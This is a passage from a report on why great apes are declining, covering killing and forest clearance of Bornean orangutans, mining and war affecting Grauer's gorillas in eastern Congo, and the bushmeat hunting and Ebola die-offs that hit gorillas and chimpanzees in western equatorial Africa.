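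The disappearance of so many orangutans from standing forest is harder to explain. Voigt and colleagues think people killed them, mainly because they know of no other good explanation. No epidemic like those among African apes seems to have struck Borneo. The arrival of orangutans from cleared land doesn't obviously explain the decline either, because if one arrives and another dies, the number in the standing forest stays the same.

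Their model gives this explanation little direct support, however. Orangutans were scarcer where more people lived, but not clearly scarcer where the model's map of estimated hunting pressure showed more hunting. The map may have been poor, or the number of people may have been a better guide to the amount of killing. In either case, the explanation has to rest mostly on other evidence.

### What villagers told interviewers

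*Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* (Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues, 2011) reports interviews that conservation groups held with 6,983 people in 687 villages in 2008 and 2009. The interviewers showed people photographs of nine mammals, and the researchers left out the answers of anyone who could not reliably recognise an orangutan. Of the remaining people who answered a question about whether they had killed orangutans, about 5 percent said they had killed at least one.

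The researchers extrapolated to the orangutan's whole range in Kalimantan. They estimated that people had killed about 1,750 orangutans in the previous year if every villager who reported a recent killing meant a different animal, or about 785 if villagers were often reporting the same animals. People's accounts of their own kills over a lifetime gave a higher average of about 2,540 a year.

These numbers seem small within a single village. Davis, Mengersen and colleagues (2013), in *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*, calculate that they amount to one orangutan per village every 1.3 to 5 years. Villagers may kill a thousand times as many pigs, deer and monkeys. But an orangutan population can withstand very few extra deaths. Earlier research cited by Massingham, Meijaard and colleagues (2023), in *Killing of orangutans in Kalimantan*, puts the limit at 1 percent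 of adults a year in poor habitat and 2 percent in good.

The survey compared the killings with a population of about 42,500 in Kalimantan, which now looks much too low. If the population was 100,000 orangutans, 785 to 1,750 killings a year would be 0.8 to 1.8 percent of it. That rate is less alarming than the original calculation, but still around the limit.

The killings also don't fully account for the losses in the island-wide study. At 2,540 a year, people would have killed about 41,000 orangutans in Kalimantan in sixteen years. Voigt and colleagues estimate that 93,000 disappeared from standing forest there, though their range goes as low as 26,500. Villagers may have concealed some killings, which are illegal, or the model may have overestimated the losses. I think both probably explain part of the gap, but neither survey can confirm this.

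Davis and colleagues used the same interviews to ask why people killed orangutans. They had usable answers from 143 villagers who had killed 328 animals between them:

| Main reason given | Villagers | Orangutans killed |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 80 | 146 |
| Fear or self-defence | 22 | 29 |
| Protecting crops | 12 | 25 |
| Traditional medicine | 5 | 24 |
| Trade in animals or meat | 3 | 66 |
| Other, including accidents, capturing infants and sport | 21 | 38 |

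Food was the main reason for 56 percent of these villagers, and crops for only 8 percent. The table leaves out one man who said he had killed 100 orangutans for medicine and, more importantly, it leaves out vague answers. In the first analysis of the survey, 41 percent of those who had killed an orangutan gave an "unknown reason", and only 14 percent said it was for food. When Davis and colleagues extrapolated to all of Kalimantan, conflicts of every kind, including fear and crop damage, made up roughly 40 to 45 percent of the killings. Food is probably still the most common single reason, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

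Many people didn't believe the results. A spokesman for the Indonesian forestry ministry called the first report "bombastic", and some of the conservation scientists who had helped organise the interviews doubted it too. Most of them thought habitat loss was far more important. Davis and colleagues suspect that outsiders idealise people who live near rainforests, and find it easier to blame large companies.

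The killing has continued. About a decade later, Massingham and colleagues interviewed 431 people in 79 villages, and in 24 of the villages somebody reported a killing in the previous ten years. They found no clear sign that conservation projects had reduced the killing, even though orangutans had attracted more than US$1 billion for conservation in two decades. The comparison is weak because only 13 of the villages had no project. The results are compatible with projects cutting the odds of a reported killing by more than half or doubling them.

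### How far indifference explains the losses

Forest clearance best fits the idea of harm through indifference. A company that fells a forest for pulpwood gains nothing from the deaths of the orangutans living there.

Killing over crops is different because the farmer means to kill the animal. But he is protecting his income, and the orangutan is often in his orchard only because someone else cleared its forest. Among villagers who had seen orangutans nearby, 23 percent of those who reported crop conflicts had killed an orangutan, compared with 7 percent of those who reported none.

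Indifference is a poor description of killing for food, because the hunter wants the orangutan's body. The animal would be safer if he had no use for it. He need not feel hostile towards it, and he may have been looking for pigs when he met it. Most people who had killed orangutans had killed only one or two in their lives. Nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone wanted to exterminate the species, but many people wanted a particular animal dead.

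Industry also contributed to more of these deaths than the 9 percent linked to clearance. Meijaard and colleagues found that people who went into the forest mainly to log, hunt or mine were more likely to have killed an orangutan than those who went to gather other forest products. Killings were also more common near logging concessions. A timber company can therefore make orangutans easier to kill even if it leaves most of the trees standing.

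### Who gained from the clearance

The companies that held the concessions gained most directly, along with their shareholders. Governments gained too. Reuters' *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025* (2026) describes Indonesia's $1.4 trillion economy as relying heavily on mining and palm plantations. Many small farmers and plantation workers earn their living from oil palm. Buyers around the world got cheap paper and timber, and cheap palm oil for food, soap and fuel.

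No buyer had to intend any harm, and each contributed very little to it. A company filing for one concession in West Kalimantan gives a density of 0.03 orangutans per hectare, or one for every 33 hectares. A hectare of mature oil palm yields perhaps 3.5 tonnes of oil a year, so 33 hectares yield about 115 tonnes. The world produces roughly 10 kilograms of palm oil per person a year. At that rate, the land that supported one orangutan could, once planted with oil palm, supply more than 11,000 people each year, and none of them could tell from the label which forest had been cleared to produce their oil.

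One person who stopped buying palm oil would change very little, because the oil would go to another customer at a slightly lower price. The people who could have prevented the harm were mainly those who granted or ran the concessions, and both groups had good financial reasons to go ahead.

### What certification and forest rules have changed

Certification schemes are meant to give buyers some influence. The main ones are the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) and, for timber and paper, the Forest Stewardship Council. Growers who want the RSPO's label must protect forest of high conservation value, and since 2018 its standard has also barred them from clearing forest for new plantations. This gives companies a reason to keep patches of forest they might otherwise clear. But the schemes are voluntary, and growers who ignore them can sell to less demanding buyers.

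Setting forest aside doesn't guarantee its safety either. In 2026, fire burned about 3,500 hectares in the concession of Kayung Agro Lestari, a palm oil company that files reports with the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. About 2,370 hectares of the burned land had high conservation value. At the orangutan density given in the company's filing, that area would support about 71 orangutans. Environmental groups found about 1,033 kilometres of canals across the concession's peatland, according to The Straits Times. Rescuers evacuated about 30 orangutans.

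The Indonesian government stopped issuing new licences to clear primary forest and peatland in 2011 and made the ban permanent in 2019. Deforestation declined for five years to a record low in 2021, partly because of such policies, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026). It then rose again. The Job Creation Law removed a requirement to keep at least 30 percent of each region under forest, and the government set aside 20.6 million hectares for food, energy and water projects. President Prabowo Subianto has called for more oil palm and dismissed worries about deforestation, arguing that oil palms are trees.

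Indonesia lost 433,751 hectares of forest in 2025, up from 261,575 in 2024, according to *Deforestation status in Indonesia 2025* (2026) by Auriga Nusantara, an Indonesian environmental group. *Deforestation in Indonesia surges 66% in 2025* reports that Kalimantan lost more than any other region and that the national total included 66,890 hectares of Bornean orangutan habitat. The forestry ministry disputes the total and counted only 166,000 hectares in the first nine months of the year, according to The Caravel's *Deforestation in Indonesia Dramatically Rose in 2025*. Much of the difference arises because Auriga includes temporary clearings and the ministry does not. But the ministry's nine-month figure was already higher than its total for any full year from 2020 to 2022, so both sources show an increase.

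Palm oil accounted for less of this clearing than its reputation suggests. Companies cleared 37,910 hectares inside oil palm concessions in 2025, about 9 percent of the national total, and 41,162 hectares became mining concessions, according to Batam News Asia's *Indonesia forest loss deforestation jumps 66 percent as food and energy push* (2026). Timber and pulpwood concessions accounted for more than either. Even a perfect certification scheme for palm oil would not have prevented most of the clearing.

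Enforcement is uneven as well. In March 2024 the forestry ministry ordered Mayawana Persada to stop logging and restore the peatland it had damaged. The company largely stopped clearing peatland but kept planting acacia where it had already felled the forest, according to Mongabay's *Indonesian company defies order, plants acacia in orangutan habitat* (2025).

In Malaysia, the states of Sabah and Sarawak control their own land and forests. Most of their orangutans live in protected areas or in natural forest that the state has licensed for logging, so the animals' future depends heavily on how the states manage timber. Across Borneo, a growing share of orangutans live in protected areas, mainly because they have been disappearing from everywhere else.

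### Orangutans in logged forest and among plantations

Orangutans don't need untouched forest. In Kalimantan and Sabah, Voigt and colleagues found more of them in selectively logged forest than on any other type of land. Logging concessions covered 29 percent of the species' range and protected areas only 22 percent, according to *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species*. A logging company that takes a few trees per hectare and keeps hunters out may therefore do more for orangutans than a badly guarded park. But the government may later let somebody convert the logged forest into a plantation.

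Some orangutans also live in patches of forest among oil palm and acacia plantations, which they cross to get from one patch to another. Researchers don't know whether these groups can last. Orangutans live for decades, so adults may remain long after a group has stopped producing enough young to replace them. Isolated animals also have trouble finding unrelated mates, and one fire or a few shootings can wipe out a small group.

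Voigt and colleagues identified 64 orangutan populations on Borneo. Only 38 had more than 100 animals, the number they take as the minimum for a reasonable chance of lasting. They expect many of the small, fragmented populations to disappear soon.

The largest populations have much better prospects. Western Schwaner, in Kalimantan, had about 40,700 orangutans in 2015, and Voigt and colleagues project that it will still have about 31,100 in 2050. For Borneo as a whole, they project a further loss of 45,300 orangutans. These figures include only losses from reduced tree cover, not from killing, so the real losses will probably be greater. On this evidence, Bornean orangutans are unlikely to die out by 2050, but they will probably disappear from many of the places where they live now, including some where the forest is still standing.

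## Grauer's gorillas: mining and war in eastern Congo

Grauer's gorillas have also vanished from forests that are still standing. They live only in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), in hills and lowlands that contain gold, tin ore and coltan, which yields a metal used in phones and laptops. Most of the miners are poor and dig by hand. A hand-dug mine destroys only a small patch of forest, but many of the miners live on wild meat.

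### From a mine to a dead gorilla

Miners and militias often camp in remote forest and hunt to feed themselves. Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016) explain in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* that this is particularly bad for gorillas because hunters prefer large animals, which each provide more meat. Killing gorillas is illegal, but they travel on the ground in groups, so hunters with guns can track them more easily than they can chimpanzees. Other gorillas die in wire snares that hunters set for antelope.

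Armed groups tax the miners, charge them for "security" and sometimes dig for gold themselves, according to IUCN's *Kahuzi-Biéga National Park* (2025), an assessment of the park that was once the gorillas' main stronghold. The assessment cites an estimate of 918 mining sites in 2011, with armed groups at 405 of them.

Mines controlled by armed groups bring hunters into the forest, and the same groups keep out the rangers who might stop them. More than 150 rangers died as a result of insecurity in eastern DRC in the twenty years before 2016, and in 2018 a militia kidnapped 27 conservation staff who were surveying wildlife in Kahuzi-Biega.

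This part of the chain is well documented because patrols keep finding mining camps. Rangers closed 14 mining camps in Kahuzi-Biega in 2016, 2 in 2017 and 20 in 2018. In Maiko National Park, further north, patrols recorded 59 active camps and 7 active mines in the first half of 2025, according to *Gorilla Journal* (2025), the magazine of the German gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe.

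There is less evidence that the miners eat gorillas. Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues rely partly on an unpublished report from 2015, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many gorillas miners kill in a year. In a survey published in 2021, Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues found about as many chimpanzees in and around Kahuzi-Biega as in the mid-1990s, but far fewer gorillas. Both apes need forest, so forest loss alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but hunting could. The survey also found that distances to mines, villages or roads partly explained where the apes lived. But villages and roads bring hunters too, as logging roads do in western equatorial Africa, so this doesn't show how much of the harm comes from mines.

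The link between electronics buyers and these forests is the least certain. Coltan contains tantalum, which manufacturers use in small capacitors, and tin goes into the solder on circuit boards. Higher prices presumably draw more people into mining, but there is little direct evidence that demand for electronics has increased mining where gorillas live. Ore is hard to trace because traders often mix it from many pits before exporting it. ITSCI, an industry scheme that tracks tin, tantalum and tungsten from the mine, has added reporting procedures intended to help protect forests and endangered species, according to its *New study gives hope for endangered gorillas in eastern DRC* (2021).

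Demand for phones explains only part of the mining, because miners also dig for gold, most of which ends up as jewellery or investments. A phone company that bought only from well-run mines would not stop gold miners from hunting in the same forest.

Miners come to the forest for ore, but those who shoot gorillas for food kill deliberately, like the hunters on Borneo.

### What the wars did to the gorillas

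The 1994 genocide in Rwanda drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into what is now eastern DRC. The war that followed, from 1996 to 2003, killed an estimated five million people. Many armed groups formed during the war, some to defend local people's access to mines.

The highland part of Kahuzi-Biega provides some of the best evidence that the war caused much of the gorillas' decline, because researchers have estimates from before and after. The number of gorillas there fell from about 258 in 1994 to 130 in 2003 and later rose, according to Mongabay's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, biggest factor in decline of Grauer's gorillas* (2024). The 2016 study by Plumptre and colleagues attributes the recovery to targeted protection by the Congolese park authority and to the return of gorilla tourism. Surveyors in the highlands found 47 percent more nests per kilometre in 2014 than in 2000.

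In the 1970s the authorities expelled the Batwa, an Indigenous people, from their land inside the park, without giving them land titles or compensation. The gorillas' steepest losses came about twenty years later, so the expulsion did not keep the gorillas safe, and the Batwa's presence can't explain those losses.

Some Batwa families returned in October 2018. According to a satellite study summarised in the *Gorilla Journal*, an area they occupied continuously lost 1,602 hectares of tree cover between 2019 and 2022, compared with 22 hectares in an area they did not enter. But interviews showed that the Batwa were fairly minor participants in a trade that supplied charcoal and timber to the cities of Goma and Bukavu, and that merchants, soldiers and armed groups also profited from it. In July 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights recognised the Batwa's right to their ancestral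 land and called on the government to return it. The Batwa still face prosecution when they try to reclaim it, according to IUCN.

### How many gorillas are left

Researchers have made two estimates of the whole population since the first one in the 1990s, and have revised the result substantially:

| Fieldwork | Method | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Nest counts along transects and on reconnaissance walks | 16,900 |
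| 2011–15 | Model based on surveys and patrol records | 3,800 |
| 2015–19 | 230 transects in Kahuzi-Biega and Oku, extrapolated to the whole range | 6,800 |

The first estimate was probably too low because the surveyors did not identify the gorillas of the Tayna and Usala forests, which would have added 1,000 to 2,000.

For the second, the researchers planned to search 120 randomly chosen squares of forest, each five kilometres across, but fighting kept them out of all but 40. They added records from other surveys, ranger patrols and community guards, which gave them data for 1,061 squares. A statistical model then estimated how much land the gorillas occupied, and the researchers multiplied this by the average density:

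19,700 km² × 0.193 gorillas per km² ≈ 3,800

Both numbers were uncertain, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1,280 to 9,050. The result implied a 77 percent loss in about one gorilla generation, and the researchers argued that the subspecies should move from Endangered to Critically Endangered.

Mongabay's *New survey nearly doubles Grauer's gorilla population, but threats remain* (2021) reports that insecurity had also kept teams from surveying the Oku community forests, next to Kahuzi-Biega. When teams did survey them, they estimated 2,244 gorillas there and 1,571 in the park. This raised the estimate for the whole range to 6,800. In Salon's *An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists* (2021), Andrew Plumptre, who led both studies, said the population had declined less than feared, rather than increased. The new figure lies well within the earlier confidence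 interval.

A fall from 16,900 to 6,800 is a loss of 60 percent, or about 4 percent a year. If the first surveys missed another 2,000 gorillas, the loss was 64 percent. Most of the loss occurred in Kahuzi-Biega, where the 1990s surveys had estimated 7,670 gorillas.

In August 2026 the IUCN published its first Green Status assessment of eastern gorillas, led by a scientist at Senckenberg, a German research institute. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorillas have declined by roughly 60 percent in about 20 years and number fewer than 7,000. These figures closely match the 2021 revision, so they most likely describe the same decline rather than a further one.

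### What would happen without conservation

The Green Status, unlike the Red List, measures how close a species is to full recovery and how much conservation has contributed. The assessors reconstructed where eastern gorillas lived around the turn of the 19th century and divided this range into five areas, four for Grauer's gorillas and one for mountain gorillas.

Each area earns points for the state of its gorillas. It gets none if they are absent, some if they are present, more if the population is viable, and full points if the gorillas also play their normal part in the forest, for example by spreading seeds. The recovery score is

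total points ÷ (number of areas × full points for one area) × 100

Grauer's gorillas scored 15 percent, which puts them in the category Critically Depleted. Mountain gorillas scored 25 percent. About 40 percent of the number of Grauer's gorillas estimated in the 1990s remain, but their score is lower because populations at high risk earn few points.

The assessors then estimated what the score would be today without past conservation, and what it would be in the future if conservation continued or stopped. As an invented example, suppose that a species scores 15 now, would have scored 5 without past conservation, and would fall to 8 within ten years if conservation stopped. Past conservation would then have added 10 points, which the IUCN calls conservation legacy. The species would lose 7 points if conservation stopped, which the IUCN calls conservation dependence.

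The assessors concluded that conservation had prevented considerably worse losses of Grauer's gorillas, and that numbers would probably fall fast without it. They think a large increase is unlikely soon because gorillas breed slowly, but recovery is possible in the long term.

These conclusions rest on the judgement of experts, more than 60 of whom contributed to or reviewed the work. The people who know these forests best often work in conservation, and may overrate what it achieves. But evidence from the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega supports their view, since gorilla numbers there halved when protection broke down and recovered when it returned.

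### Oku, Nkuba and other community forests

The assessment found that gorilla numbers had stayed relatively stable for two decades in a few places, including the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area, both managed by local communities. Most Grauer's gorillas live outside national parks, so they depend more on forests like these than on any one park.

Communities and the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, an American charity, jointly manage Nkuba, which links two national parks. Mongabay's *In DRC, community ownership of forests helps guard the Grauer's gorilla* (2021) describes how the Fund provides jobs, and training for women. This gives local people an income that depends on living gorillas and a reason to keep hunters out. The government has recognised the communities' ownership. In April 2026 the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund (2026) announced official recognition for another 700 square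 kilometres of community forest.

Communities in the Usala forest, between Maiko and the Tayna reserve, obtained legal tenure in August 2025. Before they applied, local leaders and conservation groups spent 18 months going from village to village to explain the plan and seek consent. Usala's main village is a seven-day walk from the headquarters of the gorilla sanctuary that helped with the process.

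That isolation makes it harder to tell how much community management achieved. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues found more apes in rugged and remote places, and conservationists created the Oku reserve because they already knew the area had many gorillas. Legal ownership can't explain twenty years of stability at Nkuba, because it came near the end of that period. The earlier work with communities and the remoteness probably both helped.

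Employing local people isn't always enough. IUCN SOS (2021), a conservation funding programme, credits community guards and patrols with stabilising the great apes in the Itombwe reserve, south of Kahuzi-Biega, and removing more than 1,200 traps. But the number of gorillas in the reserve's Mwana valley fell from 211 in 1996 to 73 in 2020, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Journal* (2026). If numbers have stabilised there, they did so only after most of the gorillas had gone. The reserve has 40 staff for 5,372 square kilometres. Their patrols covered about a fifth of that area in 2025 and removed another 721 traps.

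### War in the forests since 2025

All the population surveys in the table predate the current war. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, took up arms again in 2021 and captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities near the gorillas' forests, in early 2025. Congolese and Rwandan leaders signed a peace deal in Washington on 4 December 2025, but the fighting continued, according to allAfrica's *The Challenges of Protecting Wildlife From War in Eastern DRC*.

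In Maiko, some rangers stayed at their posts while the army retreated, and refused to give their weapons to militias that wanted to use the weapons in the war. Their patrols still could not reach most of the park's central sector, where several rebel groups mine and poach. Poachers in uniform killed a male gorilla there in July 2025, and another male died in September. In Itombwe, security had gradually improved by mid-2026, and the Congolese army and allied militias controlled the surrounding areas.

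Kahuzi-Biega is worse off. Rebel groups use it as a rear base for poaching and mining, with willing or forced help from local people, according to allAfrica's *Parc National de Kahuzi-Biega* (2026). On 18 July 2026, somebody shot a gorilla beside the main road in Musisi village. Local authorities quickly arrested a suspect, but the park had already suspended patrols across much of its area because of armed groups, allAfrica's *La direction du Parc national de Kahuzi-Biega consternée après l'abattage d'un gorille* (2026) reports.

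The damage to the forest may be smaller than some reports suggest. The park's head of monitoring put the area cleared between January and March 2026 at about 100 hectares, mostly for charcoal, whereas Congolese newspapers had reported tens of thousands, according to PressAfrik's *Dans le parc de Kahuzi-Biega, environ 100 hectares de forêt*. But gorilla numbers can't be judged from how much forest is still standing. The park had at least 1,500 gorillas before the latest war, and nobody knows how many have survived, according to Leral.net's *Le parc de Kahuzi-Biega et ses gorilles menacés par la guerre* (2026). The whole subspecies may therefore already number well below 6,800, and researchers cannot find out until it is safe to walk the transects again.

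## Gorillas and chimpanzees of western equatorial Africa: hunting and disease

Western equatorial Africa consists of Gabon, the Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, southern Cameroon, part of the Central African Republic and the Angolan territory of Cabinda. Nearly all the world's gorillas and about a third of its chimpanzees live there. Many hunters in the region sell what they kill, unlike the miners and militias in eastern Congo, who hunt mainly to feed themselves. By around 2000, hunters and Ebola had killed a large share of the apes in forest that looked intact from above. Gabon still had about 80 percent of its original forest at the time, and conservationists regarded the region as the apes' last stronghold.

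### How a logging road empties a forest

As on Borneo, most loggers here cut only selected trees, and gorillas can live well in the forest that remains. The greater danger comes from the logging roads. A hunter on foot can carry only a limited amount of meat, so people in roadless forest hunt mostly for their own households. With a road, trucks can bring in hunters and cartridges and take out bushmeat, the meat of wild animals. The logging camps also house many workers with wages to spend on it.

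*Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa* (Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues, 2003) describes how this trade worked in Gabon. Villages near logging roads hunted much more than villages without access to a market. Organised groups used the roads and vehicles to reach remote forest, including parks, and sent the meat to logging towns and to cities hundreds of kilometres away. Bushmeat cost about a third as much as frozen chicken, beef or fish in remote villages, but 50 percent more in Libreville, the capital, so traders could profit by transporting it. Poor people in Libreville could not afford it, and the main customers were probably in smaller towns.

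Few of these customers seem to have wanted ape meat in particular. Of 98 people interviewed in Libreville, 41 named gorilla as a meat they did not eat. Hunters mostly look for more common animals, such as pigs, monkeys and duikers, which are small forest antelopes. But a hunter who meets a gorilla has already paid for the trip, and with one or two cartridges he will get many times more meat than he would from a duiker.

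Like Grauer's gorillas, western gorillas are easy to track. They live in stable groups of about ten, and an adult male will often stand and defend his group, which exposes him to gunfire. If he dies, the group may break up, and an unrelated male may then kill the infants. Chimpanzees more often travel in small parties that can scatter quickly.

Apes can therefore be a tiny share of the catch and still die faster than they can breed. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a forest has 500 gorillas and hunters take 5,000 animals from it each year. If one animal in 250 is a gorilla, the hunters kill

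5,000 ÷ 250 = 20 gorillas a year

That is only 0.4 percent of the catch but 4 percent of the gorillas. If these gorillas breed as fast as the mountain gorillas in the earlier example, they can replace only about 3 percent. Scarcity would force hunters who lived on gorillas to stop, but those who live on duikers can keep hunting as long as there are duikers, and will shoot the remaining gorillas as they come across them.

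Walsh and colleagues calculate that hunters could sustainably take 10 to 50 times less meat from chimpanzees than from the best-selling species. Apes therefore can't supply much food for long, and people would lose very little meat if hunters spared them.

Camera traps at 22 sites across Africa provide some indirect support for this account. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Indicate Mammalian Abundance Across Broad Spatial Scales* (Kazaba, Kulik and colleagues, 2025) reports that places with more apes generally also had more of the other medium-sized and large mammals. We would expect this if hunters reduce the numbers of all large animals together, although differences in forest quality could produce the same pattern.

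### The loss of half of Gabon's apes

Before 2003, researchers usually estimated ape numbers in the region by multiplying the area of forest by a typical ape density. One widely cited 1995 estimate was 110,000 gorillas. This method cannot detect losses from hunting or disease, because it assigns the same number of apes to a forest that has lost them as to one that has not.

Walsh and colleagues compared a national nest survey from 1981–83 with surveys they made between 1998 and 2002, in which teams walked about 5,000 kilometres. They counted groups of nests and pooled the two species, since gorilla and chimpanzee nests can be hard to tell apart. They estimated nest density across the country from each place's distance to the nearest of four cities and to the nearest known human outbreak of Ebola. The number of apes had fallen by 56 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 70 percent),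 or 4.7 percent a year over the 17 years from 1983 to 2000.

The real decline may have been steeper. The later teams went to places they expected to be rich in wildlife, whereas the earlier survey covered the country more evenly. The later surveys also came before the worst of an Ebola epidemic in the north-east.

The researchers blamed mainly commercial hunting. Their best evidence was that distance from the nearest city explained 61 percent of the variation in how often they found nests, and that by 2000 only very remote areas still had healthy ape populations. This evidence is indirect, since nobody had counted how many apes hunters killed. But most of the forest near the cities remained, and it is hard to think of another cause for this pattern.

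### The regional count of 2018

The largest survey of these apes, covering the whole region, is *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018). It combined nest counts made at 59 sites in five countries between 2003 and 2013, which took 61,000 person-days of fieldwork. The researchers used a statistical model to relate nest density to factors such as roads, guards, human population and tree height, and then to estimate ape numbers between the sites.

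| | Estimate for 2013 | 95 percent confidence interval | Change, 2005–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorillas | 361,900 | 303,000–460,100 | down 19.4% |
| Central chimpanzees | 128,800 | 114,200–317,000 | no clear change |

These figures leave out infants that still share their mother's nest. They are higher than earlier estimates (150,000 to 250,000 gorillas, for example) because earlier researchers had not allowed for apes in unsurveyed areas. The number of gorillas actually declined by about 2.7 percent a year, fast enough for them to qualify as Critically Endangered.

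Walsh and colleagues warned in 2003 that, without heavy spending on law enforcement and Ebola prevention, the next decade would push gorillas and chimpanzees to the brink of extinction. That did not happen. Gabon alone still had about 99,000 gorillas in 2013, and the regional decline was slower than the one they had measured in Gabon. The chimpanzee result has a wide confidence interval, however, so chimpanzees may have declined without the surveys detecting it.

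Nobody seems to have published a newer regional count. The figure of about 316,000 gorillas in the table of great apes near the beginning almost exactly matches the 2013 estimate reduced by 2.7 percent a year for five years. If that decline had continued until 2026, about 250,000 would be left, but no one knows whether it did. *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes*, a 2026 report that confirms gorillas and chimpanzees in Angola's Mayombe National Park, still uses the 2018 study for the regional trend.

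### Roads with guards

The same survey shows that gorillas can do well near roads where there are guards. Without guards, the model predicted 55 percent more gorilla nests at 25 kilometres from a road than at half a kilometre. Gorillas in guarded areas were more numerous near roads than far from them, probably because they like the herbs that grow where loggers have let in the light. Unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road had about half as many nests as guarded forest beside one.

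The presence of guards predicted gorilla numbers better than any other factor that conservationists can influence. This correlation overstates the guards' effect if governments and charities tend to send them where there are already many apes. But gorillas gathered near roads only where there were guards, which would be odd unless hunting kept them away from roads elsewhere. Guards covered only 23 percent of the apes' range, and 59 percent of the gorillas lived outside the guarded areas.

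For chimpanzees, the best predictor was whether local people ate them. People traditionally don't eat chimpanzees on part of the coast of Gabon and the Republic of the Congo, and the model predicted 88 percent more chimpanzee nests there than in similar forest where people do. Chimpanzees lived there wherever forest remained, even though loggers had been through most of it several times. Such taboos protect chimpanzees in about 5 percent of their range, but gorillas in only 1 percent of theirs. People refuse to eat chimpanzees more often than gorillas because chimpanzees look more like humans.

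### Whether certified logging is better

Logging concessions cover about half of the apes' range, so how companies manage them matters more than the condition of any one park. The Forest Stewardship Council requires the companies it certifies to limit hunting. They close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, pay for patrols and supply workers with other meat.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, tested whether this helps. They paired seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby, and matched the sampled sites for elevation and distance to roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas. Cameras at 474 points took nearly 1.3 million photographs. Mammals heavier than 10 kilograms appeared about 2.5 to 3.5 times as often in the certified concessions,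 depending on their size. Critically Endangered species, among them western lowland gorillas and forest elephants, appeared 2.7 times as often. There was no difference for mammals below 10 kilograms.

Lighter hunting would explain why certified concessions differed from the others in large animals but not in small ones, because hunters prefer large animals, which also recover more slowly. If certified companies simply had better forest, small animals should have benefited too. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions.

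The study has limits. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already have been better managed or had more wildlife. The cameras recorded only one period, so they can't show that wildlife increased after certification. Animals that move more also pass more cameras, but this is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent difference. I think the study is good evidence that certified companies protect large mammals better than other companies do, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the certificate.

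Gorillas probably gain more from well-run logging than chimpanzees do. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* reports about 4.1 gorillas per square kilometre in the Pokola logging concession in northern Congo, compared with 1.65 across the wider landscape. Chimpanzees were most common in the national park, at about one per square kilometre. They eat more fruit than gorillas and sleep high in the trees, so the removal of large trees is likely to harm them more. They also defend territories, so driving one community out of its range can lead to lethal fights with its neighbours.

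In 2018, FSC-certified concessions covered only 7.4 percent of the apes' range. A single concession in northern Congo held about a fifth of all western lowland gorillas, so tens of thousands of gorillas may depend on one company's practices.

### The Ebola die-offs

Ebola has killed apes in places that hunters rarely reach. The virus causes severe fever and often internal bleeding, and spreads through contact with the blood or body fluids of an infected animal or person.

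Researchers first saw Ebola kill wild apes at Taï, in Côte d'Ivoire, well to the west of this region. In 1994 about a quarter of a community of 43 chimpanzees died there. A researcher who sampled one of the bodies fell ill but survived, and the case led to the discovery of a new species of the virus (Gogarten, Düx and colleagues, 2024, *An ounce of prevention is better*).

The losses in western equatorial Africa were much larger and involved another species of Ebola virus, Zaire. North-eastern Gabon had several human Ebola outbreaks from 1994, and people found dead apes near most of them. In the Minkébé forest, which covers about 32,000 square kilometres and has no roads, surveyors in 1991 had counted 75 groups of ape nests along 20 kilometres. In 2000, surveyors walked more than 2,700 kilometres and found 91 groups. Walsh and colleagues put the drop at about 99 percent. This may be somewhat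 too high, because the 1991 rate was one of the highest recorded in the region and may not have been typical of the whole forest. But hunters reported large numbers of dead apes in several parts of Minkébé, and there was little sign that hunting could explain the loss.

The best evidence comes from the Lossi Sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo, where researchers knew the gorillas individually. Between October 2002 and January 2003, 130 of the 143 gorillas they were following died, according to the NZ Herald. By the end of the outbreaks, 221 of 238 known gorillas (93 percent) had died, according to the Max Planck Society's *Ebola-outbreak kills 5000 gorillas* (2006). Nine of twelve carcasses tested positive for Ebola.

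The researchers found only 32 carcasses in the first four months, so they must have inferred many of the deaths from disappearances. Some missing gorillas might have moved away, but not into the surrounding 2,700 square kilometres, where the number of occupied nests fell by 96 percent. *Ebola Outbreak Killed 5000 Gorillas* (Bermejo, Rodríguez-Teijeiro and colleagues, 2006) derives the number in its title from this decline. In 2004 the virus killed many more gorillas in Odzala-Kokoua National Park.

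Five thousand gorillas were about 1 percent of the region's population in 2005, but nearly all of those in an area the size of Luxembourg. Strindberg and colleagues found 75 percent fewer gorilla nests in areas with an outbreak in the previous twenty years, and these areas made up about 8 percent of the range. Recovery is slow even without hunting. If 5 percent of a population survives and grows by 3 percent a year, it takes about 100 years to return to its old size. Published estimates range from 75 to 131 years.

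### What people had to do with Ebola

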